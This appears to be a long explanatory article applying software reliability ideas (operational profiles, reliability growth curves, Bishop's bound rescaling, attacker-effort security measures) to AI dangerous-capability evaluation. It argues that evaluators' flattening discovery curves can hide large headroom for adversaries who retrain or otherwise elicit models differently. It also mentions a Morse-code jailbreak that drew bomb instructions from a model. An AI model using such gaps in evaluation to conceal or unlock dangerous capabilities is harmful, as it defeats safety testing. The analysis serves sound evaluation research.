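# Operational profile mismatch between AI capability evaluators and real-world adversaries

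## What an operational profile is, and what eliciting an AI model's capabilities involves

An operational profile is a list of the things people ask a system to do, with the probability of each. The term comes from software reliability engineering, in which engineers measure how often programs fail and use those measurements to decide when a program is fit for release. They treat a measured failure rate as valid only for the pattern of use under which they measured it, because the same code may fail ten times as often, or hardly ever, under another pattern.

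People who test AI models for dangerous abilities face a version of this problem. Before a company releases a powerful model, evaluators try to find out the worst it could help someone do, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. They try one technique after another to raise the model's score on a set of tasks. Gains come quickly at first and then slow down, and eventually the evaluators stop and report the result. Other people then use or misuse the model, and they spend their effort differently and sometimes spend much more of it. Operational profile mismatch is the difference between how the two groups spend their effort. Because of this difference, a slowdown in the evaluators' discoveries may be poor evidence about what the others would discover.

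### Musa's operational profile

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, introduced the operational profile in a 1987 book with his colleagues Iannino and Okumoto. Musa recalled in *The Operational Profile* (1996) that the aim was to make testing, and therefore reliability measurements, as realistic as possible. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) treated the concept more fully and defined the profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used".

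A telephone service supplies the standard illustration. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, described "Fone Follower", a lightly disguised AT&T project. Subscribers phone in the numbers where they expect to be during the day, and the service forwards their calls, trying a pager and then voice mail if nobody answers. Its profile looks like this:

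| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after the page | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after the page | 0.10 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 |
| Audit of a section of the number database | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 |
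| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 |

Musa's team gave 15% of its test cases to fax calls because fax calls made up 15% of use. Out of 10,000 tests allocated this way, 1,500 would be fax calls, five would add a subscriber, and most likely none would test recovery from a hardware failure. Allocating tests by the profile alone therefore leaves almost none for rare events, however serious. Musa knew this and used information about how critical each operation was alongside the probabilities.

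The profile turns into a failure probability through a simple sum. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it in a form equivalent to

p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where x runs over every possible input, P(x) is the probability of that input in actual use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it does not. Suppose Fone Follower had a bug that ruined every fax. Its failure probability would be 0.15. A bug that ruined every attempt to add a subscriber would give 0.0005, which is 300 times smaller, although in each case the program has exactly one bug. Now imagine a sales office that spends half its time on the system adding subscribers. For that office the second bug means a failure probability of 0.5, and the fax bug may not matter at all.

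Besides the program, the sum depends on the probabilities and on a rule for deciding what counts as a failure, and anyone quoting a reliability figure has to state both. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly requires a reliability claim about an AI system to include a definition of failure, a specified operating envelope and documented evidence.

### The same sum for a language model

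A language model may answer the same request well on one occasion and badly on the next, so F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1. The rest of the sum stays the same. Zhao's figures come from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two reading-comprehension tests. It answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which asks multiple-choice questions at high-school level.

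If four in five of a user's tasks resemble BoolQ and the rest resemble RACE-H, the model gets about 84% of them right (0.8 × 90.9 + 0.2 × 55.2). For a user with the opposite mix, the figure is 62%, so that user sees more than twice as many errors from the same model.

The gap widens when a user needs several correct answers in a row. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, assuming that each task starts in a fresh session and that outcomes are independent. The first user has about a 17% chance of completing ten tasks in a row without a failure, and the second has a chance of under 1%.

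The mix matters more when a model performs less evenly across the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 90% and 84% on the same two tests. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues raised the share of RACE-H from 10% to 90%, their estimate for GPT-4o fell sharply, while their estimate for Sonnet 4.5 barely moved. On the raw scores, that shift takes GPT-4o from about 87% to 59% and Sonnet 4.5 from about 89% to 85%.

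As Zhao points out, no one measured the mixes in real use. The underlying paper is also inconsistent about GPT-4o's score on RACE-H, which is far below the scores of two smaller models in the table but above them in the description of the plotted results. The 55.2% is therefore best taken as an illustration, though the arithmetic would be the same with any two unequal scores.

### Drawing out what a model can do

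The reading tests vary the tasks but keep the method of asking fixed. Evaluators of dangerous abilities mostly keep the tasks fixed and vary the method, because a model's score depends heavily on how people use it. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called capability elicitation.

At its simplest, elicitation means rewording the prompt or adding worked examples. Evaluators can also build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to work, so that it can run a program, read the error and try again. They can run several copies of the model together, or let each attempt run longer on a larger token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write). They can also train the model further on the kind of task being tested, which is called fine-tuning. Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will test for and manage dangerous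 capabilities, list many of the same methods. One that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed includes fine-tuning, multi-agent setups, prompt optimisation and whichever tools raise performance most. The reviewers gave it 75% on whether its elicitation matched the likely effort of people who might misuse the model, and asked for more detail on the resources it assumed those people would have.

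*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes one definition of capability from philosophical work on machine learning, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Performance in a test is then an imperfect sign of an underlying competence, and elicitation closes the gap between the two. This definition is hard to apply to fine-tuning, because after enough further training a model can do things that the original could not have done under any prompt. It is then hard to say whether the evaluators revealed an ability or added one.

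Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) avoids the puzzle by defining elicitation as finding the score that is likely to be achievable with an amount of enhancement comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out. Under this definition, it does not matter where an ability came from, only whether such a person could get at it. But evaluators have to guess how much effort a bad actor would make. The paper acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a score, so there is no clear point at which elicitation should end. Evaluators could be cautious by putting in more effort, weighted for quality, than any threat actor (a person or group who might misuse the model) would. The paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of time, and it leaves the right amount of effort as an open question.

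A capability score is hard to interpret without the method used to obtain it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, argues that such a score is a claim about one testing configuration. It cites the evaluation group Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed once evaluators set them up better.

An effort profile is how much time, money, computing and skill a group uses in total to elicit a model's capabilities, and how it divides them among techniques. It is the equivalent of an operational profile for elicitation instead of ordinary use, with techniques in place of inputs. Four groups with different effort profiles recur in the cases that follow.

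Developers' own evaluators know the model best and can retrain it, but they usually work against a release date and have to test for many kinds of danger. External testers, such as government institutes and specialist firms, bring outside expertise but often have shorter access, commonly through the same kind of interface that customers use. People who modify open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, may individually have little money, but as a group they have no deadline, and retraining is what they do most. Well-resourced attackers, such as a state's hacking unit, have money, skilled staff and a specific target, and they will spend months on a single approach if it produces results.

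Headroom is the capability that more or different elicitation would reveal. It has to be defined relative to an effort profile. A model may have almost no headroom left for a team that spends another month writing better prompts, but a great deal for a team that spends that month retraining the model.

### The flattening curve as a reason to stop

Decades ago, software engineers formalized the argument that if testers have stopped finding many faults, few can remain. They fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the faults found as testing effort accumulates, and testers use it to estimate how many faults remain and how quickly they will turn up.

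The best known of these curves comes from Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. The expected number of faults found by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the total number of faults that testers would eventually find, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault comes to light. The formula follows from assuming that every undiscovered fault is equally likely to turn up in the next hour, so the number found per hour is b times the number left, or b(a − m). Discoveries come fast at first, then slow in proportion to the number of faults left. The failure intensity is the number of new failures or discoveries expected per unit of effort at a given moment. On this curve it equals ab·e^(−bt), which declines exponentially.

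Testers fit the curve to their failure records to estimate *a*, the expected total number of failures. Huang, Lyu and Kuo (2003), in *A Unified Scheme of Some Nonhomogenous Poisson Process Models*, note that knowing *a* can help testers judge whether software is ready for customers and how much more testing it needs. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, work through a case in which testers had seen 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time. The same curve, in different notation, gave a most likely total of 105, with 95% limits at 101 and 115, so about seven failures remained. Failure intensity had fallen from about 13 per processor hour to 0.85, and the testers could work out roughly how many more hours would bring it down to their target.

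Testers set a target failure intensity in advance, then stop testing and release the product when the estimated intensity falls to that target. For Fone Follower, the intensity began at almost 16 times the target. Musa wrote that release becomes reasonable in theory when the ratio of intensity to target reaches 1, but the team waited for 0.5 to allow for statistical error.

Musa and Ackerman explain that all this depends on the operational profile staying the same throughout and on the faults being about equally likely to cause failures. When some faults are much easier to trigger than others, they offer a second, logarithmic curve, which rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling and so gives no total. Musa adds a warning about the Fone Follower chart, where the intensity sometimes jumped after a long decline. One of the two most common causes was a change in how likely testers were to pick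 each test.

The same argument applies to elicitation, with techniques that raise the model's score in place of faults. Evaluators log each new technique that works. When the number of techniques found levels off, a curve fitted to the log estimates a total only slightly higher, and the team concludes that the model has shown nearly all it can do.

### One hundred techniques

Suppose 100 undiscovered techniques would raise a model's score. Sixty are type A (better prompts and tools) and forty are type B (retraining and very long runs). A group finds each technique at a rate of 0.4 per week multiplied by the share of its effort given to that type, so the two types are equally easy to find given equal effort. The evaluators give 95% of their effort to A and 5% to B.

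An A technique therefore turns up at 0.38 per week and a B technique at 0.02. In the first week discoveries come at a rate of 60 × 0.38 + 40 × 0.02, or 23.6 a week. The expected total after t weeks is the sum of two curves,

60(1 − e^(−0.38t)) + 40(1 − e^(−0.02t))

and the evaluators, who do not know that there are two, fit one. A single Goel–Okumoto curve with a ≈ 68 and b ≈ 0.33 does very well:

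| Week | Type A found | Type B found | Total found | Single fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 19.1 |
| 2 | 31.9 | 1.6 | 33.5 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 46.9 | 3.1 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| 6 | 53.9 | 4.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| 8 | 57.1 | 5.9 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 10 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 65.9 | 65.5 |

The fitted curve always stays within one technique of the true expected total. Real counts would scatter around these values by several techniques, so no check of fit would reveal a problem. By week 10 the evaluators have found about 66 techniques and are finding 1.2 new ones a week, a twentieth of the starting rate. Their curve predicts an eventual total of 68, so about two techniques seem to be left and stopping looks sensible.

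In fact 34 remain, about one of type A and 33 of type B. If a second group now starts work with 20% of its effort on A and 80% on B, it finds each A technique at a rate of 0.08 per week and each B technique at 0.32 per week. It therefore finds techniques that the evaluators missed at a rate of 1.3 × 0.08 + 32.7 × 0.32, or 10.6 a week, which is nine times the evaluators' current rate. Keeping the evaluators' list secret would not change this figure, since it counts only techniques that are not on the list.

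The same model on the same day has different headroom for each profile. In ten more weeks, the evaluators would find about 7 more techniques if they carried on as before, and the second group would find about 32 of the 34.

Huang and colleagues describe a curve with exactly the two-part form above, which Yamada and Osaki proposed for programs with easy and difficult errors. In that model some errors are inherently harder to find, whereas here the difficulty comes entirely from where the evaluators spent their time. Even with the right formula, the evaluators would have only seven type B discoveries to fit it to, which is consistent with very different totals. Forty techniques at a rate of 0.02 give 7.3 finds in ten weeks, and eighty at 0.01 give 7.6. More time would help somewhat, because the count passes the supposed ceiling of 68 shortly after week 12, but the evaluators had decided against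 more time because of the curve.

A single curve would have worked if the evaluators had split their effort evenly. Every technique would then have had the same rate of 0.2 a week, exactly as the Goel–Okumoto model assumes. After ten weeks the evaluators would have found about 86 techniques, and a fitted curve would have correctly put the total near 100, give or take some noise. The error grows the more the evaluators neglect one type of technique and the more techniques that type contains, and a team that has neglected a type has little information about how many it contains. These numbers are invented, and counting separate techniques simplifies what is really a continuous score.

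### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Part of the confusion comes from using one set of tests for two purposes. Musa and Ackerman distinguish two uses of system testing, which are validating that software works well enough to pass on and improving it by finding and fixing faults. Zhao calls these acceptance testing and debug testing, and compares them to a driving examination and driving practice. An examiner follows a set protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving, while an instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly. The number of failed parking attempts in a parking lesson is therefore a poor basis for estimating the learner's accident rate.

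The difference is large in practice because faults vary so much in size. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, defines the "size" of a fault as the probability that it causes a failure on an input drawn at random from the operational profile. Edward Adams studied nine large IBM products in the 1980s and found that about a third of the faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years lowers it by 0.2. A team that counted bugs would rate the first achievement higher, even though it lowers the failure rate by only a tenth as much.

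Engineers disagree about whether one kind of testing can do both jobs. Critics have long held that drawing tests at random from the profile is an inefficient way to find faults, since an expert can test the awkward cases directly. Strigini and Littlewood reply that only random testing finds faults with probabilities that match their importance in use. They also cite evidence that it sometimes finds faults quite efficiently, and they ask for more data before anyone decides which approach is better.

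Capability elicitation is fault-finding, in which evaluators look for whatever raises the score. If the model builds a working exploit under some setup, that shows it can do so under that setup. A claim that little remains to be found belongs to the other kind of testing. It concerns what particular people will discover in the future, so it needs a description of how they will spend their effort and a realistic margin of error. Zhao illustrates this with invented figures for a customer-support system, which passes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. Tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the system does not pass, even though the estimate is under the limit. Testers can sometimes reweight results from one profile to support an estimate for another, but Zhao notes that weighting cannot replace observations from regions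 that nobody tested.

Attackers are a further problem for the method because they choose their inputs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Requests in Morse code have a probability near zero in any profile of ordinary use, so a tester sampling from that profile would be right to test almost none. But anyone who knows about the weakness and wants the instructions will use Morse code every time. Zhao therefore limits the reliability method to a stated population of users, and holds that security claims also need adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning.

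## Software tested under one pattern of use and run under another

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European satellite launcher, veered off course about 37 seconds after engine ignition, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to guidance software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had never failed this way.

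The inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement, contained a routine for aligning its sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 the routine continued for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that ground staff could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and did not need the feature, but the project kept it. The board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

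The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded that limit. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then processed that unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

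Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. For this variable that was true on Ariane 4. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The unit's own tests were rigorous and covered environmental conditions beyond those expected for Ariane 5. Full flight simulations included the new trajectory, but they used a software model in place of the real unit, partly because the team considered the unit already qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the real trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

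In the sum p = Σ P(x) · F(x), the fault contributed equally to F(x) on both rockets. The inputs that triggered it had a probability P(x) of about zero on Ariane 4 and about one on Ariane 5, so a thousand more Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed it.

### Growth models fed the wrong profile

A single accident does not show how much a wrong profile usually distorts a reliability estimate. To measure that, researchers need a program whose faults they already know, so they can compare the estimate with the program's actual reliability.

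In *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996) tested a European Space Agency program that calculates the performance of antenna arrays. They compared the estimates that several reliability growth models gave during testing with the reliability they measured directly. They then repeated the comparison under different operational profiles, to imitate testers who had misjudged how people would use the program. The errors in the profile did not greatly harm the models' predictions, and the amount of harm depended on how thoroughly the program had been tested.

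In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego simulated programs with a tool called TERSE, which generated random flow graphs that map the possible paths through a program. They introduced errors into the operational profile and computed reliability estimates from four models: the Goel–Okumoto curve, the logarithmic Musa–Okumoto curve, and a version of each that also accounted for how much of the code the tests had covered. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, by Chen, Garg and colleagues, reported the same pattern for the two basic models, and both papers called for more robust models.

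The two results are compatible. Pasquini and colleagues studied one real program, and small errors in its profile may well have done little damage. But if the damage grows nonlinearly, a team that has seen a small error do little damage cannot assume that an error five times as large will do only five times as much. It also makes sense that thorough testing helps, because if testers have worked over every part of a program, few faults are left in whichever part the users favour.

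Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001) write in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement* that growth models often overestimate reliability because every testing technique has a limit to the faults it can reveal. Once testers reach that limit, they find no more faults, and the models predict an improvement in reliability that has not taken place. They propose measuring testing by code coverage as well as by time, so that hours spent on the same code count for less.

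### A worst case for any mixture of faults

In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, a 2002 paper that grew out of research for the British nuclear industry, Bishop calculates how much a change of operational profile can affect software reliability. He starts with a fixed profile and one fault.

Suppose the fault causes a failure with probability λ on any test, and testers repair it as soon as they see it. For it to cause a failure on the next test after T tests, it must first have gone untriggered T times, which has probability (1 − λ)^T. The chance of a failure on that next test is therefore

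λ(1 − λ)^T

Testers do not know λ, so Bishop finds the value that makes this expression largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = 1/(T + 1), and putting that back in gives

(1/T) · (1 − 1/(T + 1))^(T + 1)

Whatever the value of λ, the factor after the dot is less than 1/e, or about 0.37, so a single fault has less than a 1/(eT) chance of causing a failure on the next test.

After 10,000 tests, a fault that triggers once in 100 tests is almost certainly gone. A fault that triggers once in a million tests is probably still there, but it contributes only about 0.000001 to the failure probability. The largest contribution, 0.000037, comes from a fault that triggers about once in 10,000 tests.

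If the program started with N faults, and no two of them ever cause a failure on the same test, the contributions add up to a bound on the whole program's failure probability:

N/(eT)

Twelve faults and 10,000 tests give 0.00044, or about one failure in 2,300 tests. Engineers need to estimate N, the number of faults, which they can do at release from data on similar software. They do not need to know how often each fault triggers. The faults can differ by any amount in how easy they are to find, whereas the Goel–Okumoto curve requires them to be equally easy.

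### Rescaling the bound for new users

The bound holds for any test profile as long as the profile stays the same. To see what happens when it changes, Bishop divides the program into segments, which are stretches of code whose lines always run together. Segment j has L(j) lines out of a total of L. It runs q(j) times per test on average under the test profile and q′(j) times under the new one. Bishop then makes three main assumptions:

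- each fault sits in a single segment
- a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs
- every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault.

If a fault is in segment j, its bound under the new profile becomes q′(j)/q(j) times as large. The chance that a given fault is in segment j is L(j)/L. Averaging over all the segments gives the scale factor

S = Σ (q′(j)/q(j)) · (L(j)/L)

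and the bound for the new users is S · N/(eT).

Bishop's smallest example has three segments of ten lines each. The root segment always runs, followed by one of the other two, which are branches. In the table below, one profile splits the runs evenly between the branches, and the other sends 99% of them to branch 1.

| Segment | Runs per test, 50/50 profile | Runs per test, 99/1 profile | Ratio when tested 50/50, used 99/1 | Ratio when tested 99/1, used 50/50 |
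|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.505 |
| Branch 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Average (S) | | | 1 | 17.2 |

The bound does not change when a program is tested evenly and then used very unevenly, but it becomes 17.2 times as high when the program is tested unevenly and then used evenly. Both cases involve the same two profiles, so a measure of how far apart they are would not predict the effect. The effect depends on whether the new users spend much of their time in code that the testers hardly ran.

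If the testers had kept their 99/1 profile, they would have needed about 172,000 tests instead of 10,000 to bring the new users' bound back to its original level. Testing the neglected branch directly takes far fewer tests. Bishop extends the formula to include tests of individual parts of a program, and 4,900 extra runs of branch 2 alone would lower S from 17.2 to 0.84.

### Fair test profiles

The even split worked because the two branches were the same length. Bishop calls a test profile "fair" if each branch receives test runs in proportion to the amount of code that can be reached only through it. If a fork leads to 30 lines on the left and 140 on the right, 3 in every 17 runs should go left. Later forks divide their share of the runs in the same way. With a fair profile, S is 1 whatever the users do, because any rise in the bound for one branch is exactly offset by a fall in the others.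 Bishop checked this on a program with three forks and found the same bound whether users always took the shortest path, always took the longest, or split evenly at every fork.

Real programs rarely allow a fair profile. A loop may run five times for one user and 500 times for another, which raises the run count of every segment inside it without lowering the count elsewhere to match. When several parts of a program share a subroutine, a change in how often one part calls it upsets the balance for all the others. Decisions also depend on one another. If one fork tests whether a number is above 10 and a later fork tests whether it is above 20, testers cannot set the two proportions independently.

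When engineers cannot get a fair profile, they can still calculate an upper limit on S for any future users. They find the maximum number of times each segment could run and add up the ratios. The ratio would be infinite for code that the tests never ran, so Bishop treats such code as if it had run 1/(eT) times per test.

### The theory on two real programs

Bishop tested the theory on TRIPV, a program with 12 known faults that calculates a nuclear reactor's power and decides whether to shut the reactor down. He ran it 10,000 times with each of three kinds of random input. In the first, every value was equally likely. In the second, values followed a bell curve, with most near the middle of the range. In the third, most values were near the extremes, which matter because much of the program's logic checks values near the limits. Under the bell curve, 6 of the 140 executable segments never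 ran.

| Tested with | S if used with uniform inputs | S if used with extreme inputs | S if used with bell-curve inputs | Ceiling for any use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform inputs | 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Extreme inputs | 3.2 | 1 | 6.2 | 10 |
| Bell-curve inputs | 115 | 346 | 1 | 1,059 |

Bishop then measured how often each fault caused a failure under each kind of input, and used these rates to calculate how the program's reliability would grow during testing. When he simulated testing with bell-curve inputs followed by use with uniform ones, the failure probability rose by orders of magnitude but stayed within the rescaled bound. It fell when he simulated testing with uniform inputs followed by use with bell-curve ones.

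The bell-curve factors may be too low. Bishop gives the substitute rate for code that never ran in testing as 0.00037 runs per test, but his formula gives 0.000037 for 10,000 tests. If he used the larger number, the correct factors are higher.

The other program was the European Space Agency's antenna tool, with 28 known faults and two artificial profiles. The predicted scale factor was 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other, and the calculated failure rates stayed within the rescaled bounds both times. These modest factors fit Pasquini and colleagues' finding that errors in the profile did little harm to predictions for this program, although a bound on failures is not the same quantity as a growth model's prediction.

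The theory has been tested on only two programs, and Bishop says it needs testing on more. S is also an average, so the true increase would be larger if all the faults were in the worst segment, although this becomes less likely as the number of faults rises. A more serious weakness is the assumption that a fault's failure rate changes only when its segment runs more or less often. The faulty conversion ran on every flight of both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. It ran for the same length of time on different numbers, so the scale factor for that segment would have been 1. Bishop acknowledges that different numbers can change the failure rate, but the theory assumes that they do not.

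The formula can also be applied to the invented evaluators who gave 95% of their effort to better prompts and tools and 5% to retraining and very long runs. Types of technique take the place of segments, and the 60 and 40 techniques of each type take the place of lines of code. After ten weeks, the bound on new discoveries is 100/(e × 10), or 3.7 a week, and the true rate was 1.2. For the second group, which divides its effort 20/80,

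S = 0.6 × (0.20/0.95) + 0.4 × (0.80/0.05) = 6.5

and the bound rises to 24 a week, comfortably above that group's true rate of 10.6. If the evaluators had divided their effort 60/40, the profile would have been fair, and the original bound would have held for any later group.

A programmer can choose a fair split by counting the lines in an untested branch, but evaluators cannot count undiscovered techniques.

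### Counting faults without their frequency

Adams's records of faults in nine IBM products cover frequent faults as well as those that show up once in 5,000 years. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, grouped all the faults by how often they caused trouble and worked out each group's share of the failures that a typical user would see:

| Average time between failures from one fault (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
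|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two groups of faults that cause failures most often contain 1.4% of the faults and account for 53.7% of the failures, so fixing that small share would halve the number of failures. The two groups that cause failures least often contain 61.6% of the faults but account for 2.9% of the failures. The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products.

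Cobb and Mills used these figures to argue for usage testing, in which testers choose tests according to expected use, over coverage testing, in which they try to exercise every path through the code. Coverage testing is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. They calculated that fixing the next fault found by usage testing lengthens the average time between failures 21 times as much as fixing the next fault found by coverage testing.

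That advantage depends on knowing the users. The rates in the table are averages over IBM's customers, and a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years on average may cause one every week for a customer who relies on the one feature that contains it. Testing by expected use also runs rarely used code very little, and a test profile of this kind raised Bishop's bound by a factor of 17.2.

Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova, in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, studied how much the use of each component of a program can change when the profile changes. For the antenna tool, they changed two probabilities in the profile by 10 and 14 percentage points. Use of the most heavily used component could then rise or fall by at most 29%, while the limit for the least used was 81%. For an online shop, they switched from the habits of an occasional buyer to those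 of a frequent one. The possible relative change was by far the largest for the payment component, which occasional buyers rarely reach. They add that rarely used components often handle errors and recovery, so a shift in use can have the most effect on code that is very important when it runs.

A program with more faults can be the better choice when no one knows how it will be used. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, calculate reliability from the number of faults left in each module and the share of time that users spend there. In an invented example, a program has two modules, and each remaining fault has a 10% chance of causing a failure whenever someone uses its module. One team leaves ten faults, all in module 2. A customer who uses module 1 for 90% of tasks completes 93% of all tasks without a failure, but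 a customer who uses module 2 for 90% of tasks completes only 41%. Another team leaves twelve faults, six in each module, and every customer completes 53%, whichever module they use more.

Cao and colleagues argue that a team unsure of its users should plan for the least favourable plausible profile, even if this means finding fewer faults in total. Bishop is more cautious because of the assumptions behind the theory, and would add tests of the least used segments rather than replace realistic tests with fair ones. Engineers should also monitor which segments run in service, so that they can recalculate the bound when the pattern of use changes.

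## Measuring security by attackers' effort

Engineers can recalculate Bishop's bound for new users if they can describe how those users will behave. Attackers' behavior is much harder to describe, because they look for whatever the engineers overlooked and change their methods when one fails. In the early 1990s a group of British researchers asked whether reliability measurement could be extended to cover attackers.

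Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, began with a complaint about the security ratings of the time. The US Defense Department's Orange Book graded systems by the safeguards that went into their design and development. A higher grade probably helped, but it gave no estimate of how well a system would resist attack in use. They wanted a measure of behaviour, such as the failure rates that reliability engineers already had, and they built it by matching the terms of one field to the other:

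| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Failure | Breach |
| Pattern of use | The population of attackers and what they do, together with ordinary use |
| Time in operation | Effort spent by attackers |
| Time to the next failure | Effort to the next breach |

Effort is a better measure of security than time because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak its defences are. Effort includes an attacker's money, hours, experience and ability. It also includes work that never touches the target, such as studying manuals or practising on another copy of the system. Some effort takes almost no time. For example, a bribe takes only a moment to offer, and its chance of success depends on its size.

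### The security function

Littlewood and colleagues define the security function as the probability that a system survives a given amount of effort without a breach:

R(e) = P(E > e)

Here e is the effort spent so far, and E is the effort the next breach will take, which nobody knows in advance. In the simplest case, every further hour of attack has the same chance of success, however many hours have already failed. Then R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the average effort to a breach. If m is 100 hours, the system has a 61% chance of surviving 50 hours of attack, a 37% chance of surviving 100 and a 5% chance of surviving 300.

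The hazard rate is the chance of a breach per further unit of effort, given that none has happened yet. It is constant in this example, but there are reasons to expect it to change. Attackers will probably try their most promising ideas first, so each failure leaves them with worse ones and the hazard rate falls. They also learn about the system, which raises it. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two tendencies might roughly cancel, and left the question to experiment. They also allowed that R(e) might never reach zero, in which case some systems would survive unlimited effort.

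A falling hazard rate looks much like the evaluators' flattening curve, and it can result entirely from one attacker trying their most promising ideas first. A second attacker with different ideas would start with their own most promising ones.

R(e) gives the chance of a breach only for a stated effort. To estimate the chance of a breach during a system's lifetime, its owner also needs to know how much effort attackers will put in over that time. Littlewood and colleagues dealt only with resistance to a stated effort, partly because data on attackers' effort are hard to get and partly because they saw resistance as more naturally a property of the system. Evaluators of AI models can likewise separate what a model does under a stated amount of elicitation from how much elicitation a threat actor will carry out.

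### Why attackers have no fixed profile

Reliability engineers assume that they could in principle list every input a program might receive. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every attack even in principle, since attackers sometimes have to invent one that nobody has thought of. An attack that starts with a probability of zero can become likely as the attacker learns about the system, and lines of attack that have failed become less likely because attackers abandon them. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability engineers work with.

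Attackers adapt their inputs to the results of earlier attempts, so each P(x) in the sum p = Σ P(x) · F(x) depends on those results. This undermines the sum, as well as growth curves, which assume that the profile stays the same throughout. Littlewood and colleagues did not think this ruled out using probability. To the owner, an invented attack looks much like a freak accident, since both are inputs the owner had not thought of.

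They also argued that an owner and an attacker can reasonably hold different probabilities for the same breach. Even an owner who knew every weakness in the system would not know which attack was coming, while the attacker chooses the attack but does not know whether it will work. The owner may also fail to notice some breaches. One partial remedy is to run a security test in which the organisers record every breach, then compare the record with the owner's estimate. An owner who was too optimistic during the test should expect to be too optimistic afterwards, provided the test attackers resembled the real ones.

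Failed attacks can also be valuable. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible passwords and an attacker has tried 900 without success. Anyone who buys the list of failures needs about 50 more guesses on average instead of 500. The effort a breach takes therefore depends on what earlier attackers passed on.

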